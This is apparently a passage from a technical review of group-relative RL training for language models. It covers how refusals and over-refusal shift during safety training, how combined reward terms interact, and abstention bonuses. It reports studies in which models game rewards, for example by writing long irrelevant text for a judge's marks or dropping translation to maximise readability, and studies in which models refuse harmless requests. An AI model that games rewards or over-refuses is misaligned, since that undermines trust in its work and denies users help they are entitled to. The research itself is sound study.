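The drift penalty still applies when every answer in a group receives the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominated the update on 190 math problems that a model had always or never solved in 512 attempts. On harmful requests, the penalty would help preserve the starting model's behavior, whether it refused or complied.

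### How refusals could erode or spread

Suppose training uses equal numbers of harmful requests, which the model refuses 98% of the time, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it refuses 40% of the time. The right behavior earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With mean-centered advantages, the push on each kind of request is proportional to the refusal rate times the compliance rate. The push toward refusing harmful requests is then 0.02, and the push toward complying with harmless ones is 0.24, about 12 times as strong. With standard GRPO and groups of eight, it is 9 times as strong.

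If every update carries over in full between harmful and harmless requests, refusals of both decline until the updates toward and away from refusing balance. The model then refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A model that starts out refusing 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones ends at the same rates, so training increases both its refusals of harmful requests and its over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

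The average reward rises in both cases, so groups whose answers all agree are not leading training away from higher reward. The harm comes from the assumption that the model can only become more or less willing to refuse across all requests. If it learned to distinguish the two kinds of request better, it could improve on both.

It follows from the formula that a group gives no training signal when all its answers agree, but the evidence for the rest of the mechanism is indirect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests also learn to react to harmless wording in those requests, and then refuse harmless requests with similar wording. Those models were trained with supervised learning, in which the model imitates given answers, so their training involved no comparison groups.

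Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, observed that a different behavior carried over from harmful prompts to harmless ones under GRPO. On harmful prompts, they rewarded a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. The safety of the answers leveled off early, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful. The reasoning also became more harmful on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

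None of these studies measured how much of a change in refusals comes from mixed groups on other prompts. A control run like that of Che and colleagues, with the advantages on dangerous-sounding harmless prompts set to zero, could measure it.

### Both kinds of error in training

Lee, Moon and colleagues trained on a mixture of 40% harmful prompts, 30% harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 30% general instructions. They rewarded the model for not refusing the last two kinds. The table shows two runs for each reward. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard test for over-refusal.

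| Model and reward on harmful prompts | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Jev's probability, rounded | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
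| Another judge's yes-or-no verdict | 17.0%, 19.7% | 6.4%, 5.2% | 19.2%, 15.5% |

On Llama, rounding led to more harmful answers and somewhat less over-refusal. This would be expected if harmful prompts lose influence when more of their groups provide no training signal. But rounding also changes which answers are rewarded, because an answer with an estimated 45% chance of being harmful now receives the full reward. Jev's unrounded probability greatly increased over-refusal on Qwen but not on Llama, so the reward alone does not determine whether over-refusal increases.

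With the rounded reward, the share of answers to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but a second judge considered harmful rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. In a later breakdown, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. The second judge probably overstates the harm. When people reviewed similar disagreements from runs with the unrounded reward, they labeled only 13% of the answers harmful.

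The mix of training prompts also affects how often a model refuses. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. Models trained on more harmful prompts resisted attacks better but refused more harmless requests. With only harmful prompts, the reward soon leveled off and the model refused harmless requests as well. Once a model refuses everything, its answers to each harmful prompt all earn the same reward, so those groups provide no training signal. Without harmless prompts in the mix, nothing in the reward discourages the excessive refusals. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Such prompts are especially likely to produce mixed groups, in which the model refuses in some answers and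 complies in others.

The data mix can have a similar effect without any groups. In supervised safety training, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%, and over-refusal fell from 32.4% (11 of 34 test prompts) to 5.9% (2 prompts). At 60% general data it rose to 11.8%, but that is an increase of only two prompts. Kim and colleagues found that their supervised models were mostly insensitive to the mix.

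There is less evidence on the choice of group itself. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. They used GRPO with groups of five answers to the same prompt. An earlier study had sampled one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst answers. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that comparing answers to the same prompt is safer because it reinforces only behaviors the model produces consistently.

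This overstates the protection. If a harmful answer earns 1 while the other four in its group earn 0, it gets a standardized advantage of +2, the highest possible in a group of five. On average, 32 groups of five contain as many harmful answers as a pool of 160. Training only on the pool's highest- and lowest-scoring answers does give a rare, high-scoring answer more influence, because it discards the 140 answers in between. The two studies also used different algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of grouping.

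*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reweights the answers within a group so that a lone over-refusal among helpful answers has more effect. This slightly improved the model's helpfulness score on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal.

### Groups with no safe answer

Groups that provide no training signal are most dangerous when every answer in them is unsafe. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a safety reward of 0 or 1. In half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe. GRPO gives each of these answers an advantage of zero, just as it does when every answer in a group is safe. The researchers call this advantage collapse. On difficult prompts, the model's answers remained mostly unsafe and became more varied in meaning,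 a pattern they call unsafe diversification.

They attribute the diversification to an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output. When the safety rewards cancel, only this bonus and the drift penalty remain. The researchers prove that, among equally rewarded unsafe answers, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to

(starting probability)^α, where α = drift weight / (drift weight + entropy weight)

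Both weights were 1 in their training, so α is 1/2. Three unsafe answers with starting probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% would move to 59%, 26% and 15%.

The proof covers only unsafe answers, so it shows why they become more varied but not why they persist. Applied to all answers, the same flattening would make a rare safe answer more likely relative to a common unsafe one. The problem may also be milder with a weaker entropy bonus. Kim and Kumar mostly used a weight of 0.001.

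### Supplying the missing refusal

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the lack of safe answers by adding an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier filters the answers, and supervised training then teaches the model to give the accepted ones without the instruction. The training data also include the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

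To test whether the instruction was necessary, they sampled five answers per prompt without it and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter 3% of the time, so most of the data came from requests that the model already handled well. They measured safety error, the average of a model's harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and its over-refusal rate on XSTest. For Qwen3-8B, it was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training with this filter and 4.5% after training with ThinkSafe.

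GRPO training lowered Qwen3-0.6B's safety error from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe reached 29.7% in about three hours. GRPO's reasoning score was slightly higher, at 45.7% compared with ThinkSafe's 44.0%. Like GRPO, a third method sampled answers from the current model, but it compared each token with what the original model would write if told to refuse harmful requests. It reached a safety error of 28.9% in 37.2 hours. Sampling from the current model can therefore produce good results if the training signal indicates what a safe answer looks like.

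Chen and colleagues use ThinkSafe's safe answers in a modified form of GRPO called Beacon. Beacon trains the model to imitate a safe answer to each harmful prompt, so the model can learn even when all its own answers are unsafe. Beacon also pairs the best answer in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in advantage.

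Beacon separates safety from usefulness by rewarding only safety on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty therefore earns 0.6, instead of the 1 it would earn for safety alone. An extra penalty discourages drift on harmless prompts.

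Each cell in the next table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8%, 0.8% | 33.0%, 0.8% | 5.8%, 2.8% | 1.9%, 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0%, 0.4% | 20.0%, 2.0% | 5.6%, 1.2% | 2.1%, 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.9%, 1.2% | 30.8%, 6.4% | 39.2%, 0.4% | 21.5%, 0.4% |
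| DeepSeek-8B | 52.0%, 0.4% | 13.0%, 25.6% | 24.9%, 1.6% | 8.2%, 0.4% |

On DeepSeek-8B, the safety error was 16.12% with GRPO and 6.27% with Beacon. Nearly two-thirds of this gap comes from over-refusal (25.60% with GRPO, 0.40% with Beacon). On HarmBench, GRPO led to slightly fewer harmful answers than Beacon (18.8% compared with 20.9%). The sharp rise in over-refusal fits the account of how refusals spread, since the model at first refused almost no harmless requests. But GRPO had a much smaller effect on over-refusal in the other three models.

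GRPO appeared to weaken refusals in one case. On StrongREJECT, one of the three benchmarks, it raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B from 8.3% to 32.0%. That share fell slightly on the other two benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B improved on all three.

Tests of Beacon's components on Qwen3-8B give more evidence that refusals can spread. Adding the filter on pairs to GRPO raised over-refusal from 2.0% to 10.2%, and adding the safe answers raised it to 14.4%. The changes to the reward and the drift penalty then lowered it to 1.2%.

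The same tests give mixed evidence on whether the safe answers help. Adding them to the filter raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but removing them from the complete method lowered it only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The reported safety errors are also inconsistent. One model's error is 2.36%, although its 14.4% over-refusal rate alone should add 3.6 points to the average.

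General remedies for groups whose answers all agree did not reduce safety errors on Qwen3-8B. The error rate was 16.1% with GDPO and NGRPO and 16.5% with MDP-GRPO, compared with 15.5% with GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating advantage collapse alone is not enough.

The baseline theorem suggests why adding an imaginary answer to the group, as some remedies do, may not help. If the imaginary answer counts as safe and earns 1, while the eight real answers are unsafe and earn 0, each real answer gets a standardized advantage of −0.35. The group now produces an update, but if the model never gives a safe answer to that prompt, pushing all its answers down equally has no effect on average. Each update mostly moves probability from the sampled unsafe answers to other unsafe ones. Supervised training gives the model examples to imitate, and using it before GRPO lowered the safety error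 to 12.5%.

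## What happens to an honesty bonus mixed with other rewards?

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a group of eight wrong answers contributes nothing to training. If the trainer adds a small bonus for cautious wording, the rewards for those answers differ only in the bonus. The size of its effect then depends on whether the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing them or normalizes each one separately.

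### Add first or normalize first

Write z(R) for a reward after standardizing it within the group, C for the correctness reward, B for the bonus and w for the bonus's weight. The two orders of operation are:

add first: A = z(C + wB)
normalize first: A = z(C) + w × z(B)

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards together before normalizing them within each group. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the phrase "I may be wrong" earns 0.01, which the designer intends as a tie-breaker. In one group of eight answers, all are wrong. In another group of eight, four are right. Each group has one wrong answer that contains the phrase.

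| Method | Cautious answer, all eight wrong | Cautious wrong answer, four right | Right answer, four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardize | +2.65 | −0.98 | +1.00 |
| Standardize separately, 0.01 inside the bonus | +2.65 | +1.65 | +0.62 |
| Standardize separately, then multiply the bonus by 0.01 | +0.03 | −0.97 | +1.00 |
| Add, then mean-center | +0.01 | −0.49 | +0.50 |

When the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing them, the cautious answer in the all-wrong group gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as the only right answer in another group would get. Most groups on very hard questions contain no right answer, so the honesty bonus often determines the whole update on those questions. In the evenly split group, the correctness reward varies much more than the bonus, so the cautious phrase raises a wrong answer's advantage by only 0.02, compared with 3.02 in the all-wrong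 group.

Normalizing each reward separately keeps the other rewards from swamping the bonus, but it can make the bonus too strong everywhere. If the 0.01 weight is already included in the bonus, standardizing cancels it, and the cautious wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the right answers. The weight has its intended effect only if the trainer applies it after standardizing.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the drowning effect. In a large group with unrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the combined advantage equals that reward's spread divided by the spread of the total. For the bonus in the evenly split group, this correlation is less than 0.01. When two unrelated rewards are normalized separately before being added, the correlation is 0.71 for each, whatever their scales.

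In one experiment, a small model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62. Normalizing the two rewards separately raised readability to 0.76 and accuracy to 0.69. Another model trained with GRPO stopped translating into Japanese and rephrased the source in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability.

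*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that if one reward tends to be high when the other is low, their sum may vary so little that dividing by its standard deviation magnifies noise. Suppose right answers earn 1 and honest admissions of ignorance earn 0.9. In a group split evenly between them, the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the admissions an advantage of −1, the same as if they had earned 0.

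In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward separately, apply the weights and then rescale the totals across the batch. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for the calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the output format. Over five runs, an average of 80.7% of outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3% for GRPO, and tool accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2%. When they added the rewards and only mean-centered them, the model never produced the correct format. Without division by the spread, the format reward may have counted for too little next to the tool-call reward, which had six times its range.

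Liu and colleagues also argue that normalizing each reward separately preserves differences that are lost when rewards are summed. In their example, three answers each earn one point, two for one reward and the third for the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say separate normalization would not. With equal weights, however, separate normalization also gives all three zero, because the two standardized rewards are opposites and cancel.

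### When the bonus is all that varies

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a small added reward dominated groups of failed attempts. Wang trained language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where completing a task earned 10 points. At every step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next and earned a reward when its predictions became more accurate. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 points per attempt.

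When all the attempts in a group failed, most of the remaining variation in reward came from the prediction reward. The rest came from a penalty for invalid actions, but runs with only that penalty did not collapse. Dividing by the spread raised advantages in these groups from about 0.1 to between 5 and 9. The advantages could exceed 2.65 because Wang's software compared every step of four attempts, up to 200 steps.

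All eleven runs that kept both this reward and the usual division by the spread collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly but completing none of the tasks. The paper's title refers to a thought experiment about an agent that avoids surprise by staying in a dark room. Cutting the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, because dividing by the spread cancels the weight.

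The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model, mostly from single runs.

| Added reward | Normalization | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standardized | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Standardized | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Standardized, groups of failures dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction | Each reward standardized separately | 31.2% and 42.2% |
| Random, with the same spread | Standardized | 23.4% |
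| Prediction | Mean-centered | 51.6% |
| None | Mean-centered | 52.6% |

Mean-centering made the prediction reward harmless, though not useful. Separate normalization prevented the collapse but did worse than leaving the reward out, and Wang describes it as a capped version of the same amplifier. The random reward seriously reduced success but did not drive it to zero, so a complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to earn.

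A model can easily learn to earn a bonus for cautious phrasing, but this bonus might do less harm to accuracy. Once every answer contains a cautious phrase, the bonus no longer varies within a group, so standardizing has no difference to magnify. Wang saw something similar when rewarding an agent's own reports of confidence. The reports were always positive, and the agent completed 49.5% of tasks, the same as without the reward. A bonus for cautious wording would therefore be more likely to produce a model that hedges every answer, which makes its hedges uninformative. If the bonus is for "I don't know", the same process produces a model that never answers.

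### An easy reward against a hard one

Two rewards can also compete when neither is small. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a model that can either try to solve a problem, which earns a point from one reward if it succeeds, or take a shortcut, which always earns a point from the other. They prove that if the two points count equally and solving sometimes fails, the average GRPO update eventually leads the model to take the shortcut every time, even if it starts out mostly solving problems. This remains true when some, but not all, answers earn both points.

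The comparison group is not the cause, since the proof also covers mean-centered advantages and the exact gradient of the expected reward. When no answer can earn both points, the result follows from Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison of a certain reward with an uncertain attempt. Here a successful attempt earns the same reward as the certain option, so the certain option has the higher expected reward.

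Grouping affects how small the shortcut's reward must be for the model to keep solving problems. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe shortcut reward, as a fraction of the reward for solving, for groups of eight answers in which no answer can earn both rewards.

| Success rate when solving | Mean-centered | GRPO, model starts out mostly solving | GRPO, model starts out mostly taking the shortcut |
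|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

With mean-centered advantages, the limit on the shortcut's reward, as a fraction of the reward for solving, is the success rate. GRPO allows a larger shortcut reward on easy problems and a smaller one on hard problems, where many groups contain no solution. Those groups have only two different rewards, so GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the shortcut's reward. At a success rate of 20%, a shortcut reward of even a thousandth of the reward for solving was too large from either starting point.

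If the shortcut is "I don't know", a designer may want the model to take it on a question it solves only 20% of the time. But under GRPO, the designer can no longer adjust the size of the bonus to set the success rate below which the model should say "I don't know".

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer and for an answer under 200 tokens. When trained for correctness alone, the model solved 63% of the test problems in at least one of four attempts. With both rewards, it wrote bare guesses about nine tokens long and solved 22%. Mean-centering and separate normalization did no better, at 21% and 22%. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the model also solved only 21%.

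Liu and colleagues observed a milder version of this competition when they used one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. Under both orders of normalization, their models met the length target within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

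### Bonuses for right answers only

Both teams got better results by giving the bonus only to correct answers. Li and colleagues scored wrong answers 0, correct answers 0.5, and correct, short answers 1. Their model solved 58% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Liu and colleagues used the same condition and normalized the rewards separately. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of its answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

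In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a bonus of this kind partly to get a training signal from groups whose answers are all correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and a correctness reward, the share of answers with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%. The model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

In PAPO, a judge model also rates the reasoning in each right answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. PAPO standardizes correctness over the whole group and this reasoning score over the right answers only, then adds the two. The OlympiadBench score rose to 51.3%. When Tan and colleagues used the reasoning score as the only reward and applied it to all answers, accuracy first rose to 44.0%, then fell to 2.4% as the model learned to earn full marks with long, irrelevant text.

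Multiplying correctness by the reasoning score before standardizing reached only 46.7%. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal in groups whose answers are all right. But in those groups the product equals the reasoning score, so both methods give the same advantages. They differ only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Suppose four of eight answers are right, three with a reasoning score of 1 and one with 0.5. The answer that scored 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.13 from the product but −0.73 from PAPO. It would still get −0.73 if it had scored 0.99, so PAPO also magnifies small differences in reasoning score.

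Restricting the bonus to right answers works better for a brevity bonus than for an honesty bonus. "I don't know" would never earn the bonus because it is never a right answer, and a hedged answer would earn it only when it is right. If a model is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, the expected bonus for hedging is nine times as large on the easy question, where a hedge is least useful. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because it rewards low confidence when the answer is wrong.

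### An abstention bonus after normalization

These experiments show how rewards interact in translation, tool use, household tasks, mathematics and programming, but none of them measured honesty. *TIAR* measures abstention directly. It starts from the *TruthRL* rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then adds a bonus of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that are correct. The bonus is negative when most attempts are correct.

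The earlier hard question got one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. One of the six attempts was right, so the bonus is 0.67.

| Answer | No bonus | Bonus included in the reward | Bonus added after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.12 | +1.54 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | +0.71 | +1.15 | +1.37 |
| Wrong | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

Including an honesty bonus in the reward raises the mean and spread of the group's rewards, which lowers the right answer's advantage. *TIAR* calls this the coupling problem and avoids it by adding the bonus after standardizing.

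Adding the bonus late protects the right answer less than the table suggests. In the earlier toy model, making abstention more likely takes probability from every other answer, so adding the bonus late still reduces the total push toward the right answer from 2.12 to 1.95. Including the bonus in the reward reduces it to 1.54. With mean-centered advantages, the push falls from 1.5 to 1.33 either way, so adding the bonus late helps only by keeping it out of the spread.

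The bonus also doesn't change when the model should abstain. If p is the success rate, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average and an abstention earns 1 − 2p with the bonus, so abstaining still earns more only when p is below 50%. The bonus doubles the difference between the two average rewards.

The measured effects are small. On AbstentionBench, a Llama model trained with the bonus in the reward was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than one trained without it. Its abstention F1, a score that falls when a model abstains too rarely or too often, was 0.15 points higher. Adding the bonus after standardizing gave a higher F1 than no bonus on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same overall accuracy (72.6% versus 72.7%).

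Multiplying the late bonus by 0.3 gave worse results than using the full bonus or none. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 37% with the reduced bonus, 55% with the full bonus and 54% without it. The dip has no obvious cause, and each result comes from one training run of about 20 steps, so chance differences between runs could explain much of the pattern.

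*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for reducing false statements in answers based on retrieved documents, uses the opposite order, combining its rewards into one before standardizing. Its rewards for answering depend on confidence, and its reward for abstaining depends on how reliably the group answers the question. These adjustments to the size of the rewards have no effect in any group with only two different rewards, because standardizing removes them.

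Ma and colleagues' DCPO provides the clearest evidence that separating rewards can help honesty. Without separate advantages, it became less accurate and less well calibrated. But DCPO also applies each advantage to a different part of the response, so the benefit may come from that rather than from normalizing the rewards separately.

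## What if answers are compared with a reference answer or with each other?

A trainer can replace the group's average with the score of a reference answer, such as one stored before training began. Only subtracting that score as a baseline leaves the average update the same, but making the reward itself depend on beating the reference answer, or on the other answers in the group, changes what training maximizes.

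### Subtracting the score of a reference answer

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning and scored them with a reward model. During training with PPO, they subtracted the average of these scores from the reward of every new answer to the same prompt. A separate reward model scored the resulting Llama 7B model's answers higher than those of a model trained with ordinary PPO on 74.0% of summarization prompts, but on only 54.4% of dialogue prompts and 51.8% of safety prompts. In another experiment, attacks drew harmful answers from a Mistral-7B model trained with this method 4.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for one trained with ordinary PPO. That figure doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

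They explain the gains with a theorem about the average contrastive reward:

average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(r ≠ r_ref) × (2q − 1)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's two error rates, and q is the chance that an answer is truly good. The paper concludes that contrastive rewards give less influence to prompts that are hard or that the reward model judges unreliably. But the formula can't hold in general. When training starts, the model is the same one that wrote the stored answers, so the average difference must be zero. Yet with an error-free reward model and q at 80%, the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.19.

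The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the stored answers, because Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a running factor that restored the original reward's average size. If the original reward's average size were 5 and the contrastive reward's were 1, the factor would be 5, and differences between answers would count five times as much relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

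*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the reward of the model's greedy answer, made by choosing the most likely token at every step, from the reward of a sampled answer. This baseline changes as the model improves, and it requires generating one extra answer per prompt instead of training a critic. In training Llama2-7B, ReMax reached the same average reward as PPO about twice as fast. GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 63.6% of the time, though ReMax also tended to write longer answers, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. Researchers still compare other methods with ReMax, for example in *SPPO* (2026).

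For a model with two possible answers, Li, Xu and colleagues give a proof that the greedy baseline reduces noise as long as the better answer has a probability of at most 50%. The proof omits a factor equal to the baseline, so the result holds only when the greedy answer's reward is positive. Suppose a right answer earns +1 and has a probability of 40%, and a wrong one earns −1. With no baseline, the update raises the right answer's score by 0.6 if the right answer is sampled and by 0.4 if the wrong one is. The greedy answer is the wrong one, so the greedy baseline is −1, and with it the increases become 1.2 and 0. The average increase is 0.48 either way, but the updates are much noisier with the baseline. Abstention rewards often penalize wrong answers in this way.

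### Learning from pairs

Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, use each answer in a pair as the reference for the other. The method first adjusts each reward for drift:

adjusted reward = R − β × log(current probability / starting probability)

The first answer's advantage is its adjusted reward minus the second's, and the second answer's advantage is the negative of that. With freshly sampled pairs, this is RLOO with groups of two. The method also works on old pairs without correcting for their age, because the advantages are all zero only when every answer has the same adjusted reward. That happens at the policy that best balances reward against drift, no matter which model wrote the pairs.

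*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted the method because it works with any kind of reward, including a judge's ratings, and needs no critic. Yao and colleagues later gave a similar account of group-based training in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. In their account, old answers are usable if the trainer limits how far each update moves the model and chooses the data carefully.

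GRPO also learns from contrasts, because its step with right-or-wrong rewards is σ × (s₊ − s₋), as derived earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) treats GRPO as a contrastive loss with a drift penalty, where the right and wrong answers come from the previous version of the model.

This view predicts where training ends up. Without clipping, the policy that maximizes GRPO's objective in one round multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β the weight of the drift penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate in the previous round. Therefore

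new odds of being right = starting odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

If a question starts with a 20% success rate and β is 1, the success rate rises to 75% after one round, drops to 72% after the second and eventually settles at 68%. With mean-centered advantages, the advantages of right and wrong answers always differ by 1, so the success rate rises to 40% after one round and stays there.

If the reward ignores hedging, the same formula multiplies the probabilities of all right answers to a question by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so the hedged share of right answers and the hedged share of wrong answers stay the same. In the earlier example, the model hedged 25% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so it hedges 65% of all its answers at a success rate of 20% and 41% at a success rate of 68%.

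### Groups of two

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a sum over every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the group. A group of two contains at most one such pair. If the rewards differ, the standardized advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is

∇log π(better answer) − ∇log π(worse answer)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same difference. It trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, usually by a human rater, and multiplies the difference by a weight that shrinks as the model comes to favor the better answer more than a reference model does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes two-rollout GRPO in approximately this form, with the model from before the update as the reference. At the first update the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight, and DPO and GRPO update the model in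 exactly the same direction. After that their directions diverge, because GRPO has no weight that shrinks gradually and relies on clipping to stop pushing the model further.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *It Takes Two* that GRPO with two rollouts per prompt performed about as well as with sixteen, while using an eighth as many rollouts and cutting training time by more than 70%. They argue that GRPO works because of the contrast between answers, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the average reward.

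Group size also changes the objective slightly. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation doubles every nonzero advantage. GRPO with groups of two therefore maximizes average accuracy, as Dr. GRPO does, whereas groups of sixteen give extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

*ReNCE* (2026) objects that the contrastive view doesn't by itself specify an objective, since the main method that Wu and colleagues derive from it is still GRPO. It proposes its own contrastive method, which outperformed a version of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs from the model. It also calls earlier comparisons between that version of DPO and GRPO inconclusive.

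### Beating a cautious or a bold reference

Suppose a right answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A trainer with one stored reference answer to the question can subtract the reference's score from the score of the model's answer, or give a reward of 1 if the model's answer scores higher than the reference, ½ if they tie and 0 if it scores lower.

| Reference answer | Right, "I don't know", wrong: score minus reference | Right, "I don't know", wrong: win or loss | Success rate at which answering breaks even, win or loss |
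|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | +1, 0, −1 | 1, ½, 0 | 50% |
| Confident and right | 0, −1, −2 | ½, 0, 0 | 0% |
| Confident and wrong | +2, +1, 0 | 1, 1, ½ | 100% |

Subtracting the reference answer's reward shifts all three rewards by the same amount. Whichever reference the trainer picks, answering and abstaining therefore have the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right. Apart from the effects of noise and clipping described earlier, how cautious the reference is does not affect how cautious the model becomes.

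When the reward depends only on whether an answer beats the reference, the choice of reference determines what the model learns. If the reference is a confident right answer, abstaining loses just as a wrong guess does, so the model should always guess. Abstaining always wins against a confident wrong answer, so in that case the model should never risk an attempt. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 would change none of these results, because the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the reward.

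A trainer might instead draw the reference at random from an older model's answers. On the hard question from the first example, that model gave one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. Abstaining then earns an average reward of 0.75, and attempting an answer earns as much only if the new model is right at least 70% of the time. On the easy question, where the older model gave seven right answers and one abstention, the required success rate is 11%. The older model's mistakes make the new model cautious on the same questions, and the required rate on the hard question stays at 70% even after the new model has improved.

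Stated probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the reference forecast is 70%, and the forecast with the better Brier score wins. Any forecast above 70% wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, while the honest forecast of 60% wins only 40% of the time. A forecast of 99% wins as often as one of 71%. If the reference is 50%, the honest forecast wins as often as a forecast of 99%, so the comparison doesn't discourage overconfidence. If the reference is 99% and the scale goes no higher, the model does best by matching it.

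### When answers affect each other's rewards

Some rewards depend on the other answers in the group. For example, a trainer who wants varied answers might give a bonus to each answer that differs from the others. The baseline theorem then no longer applies, because an answer can change the rewards that make up its baseline.

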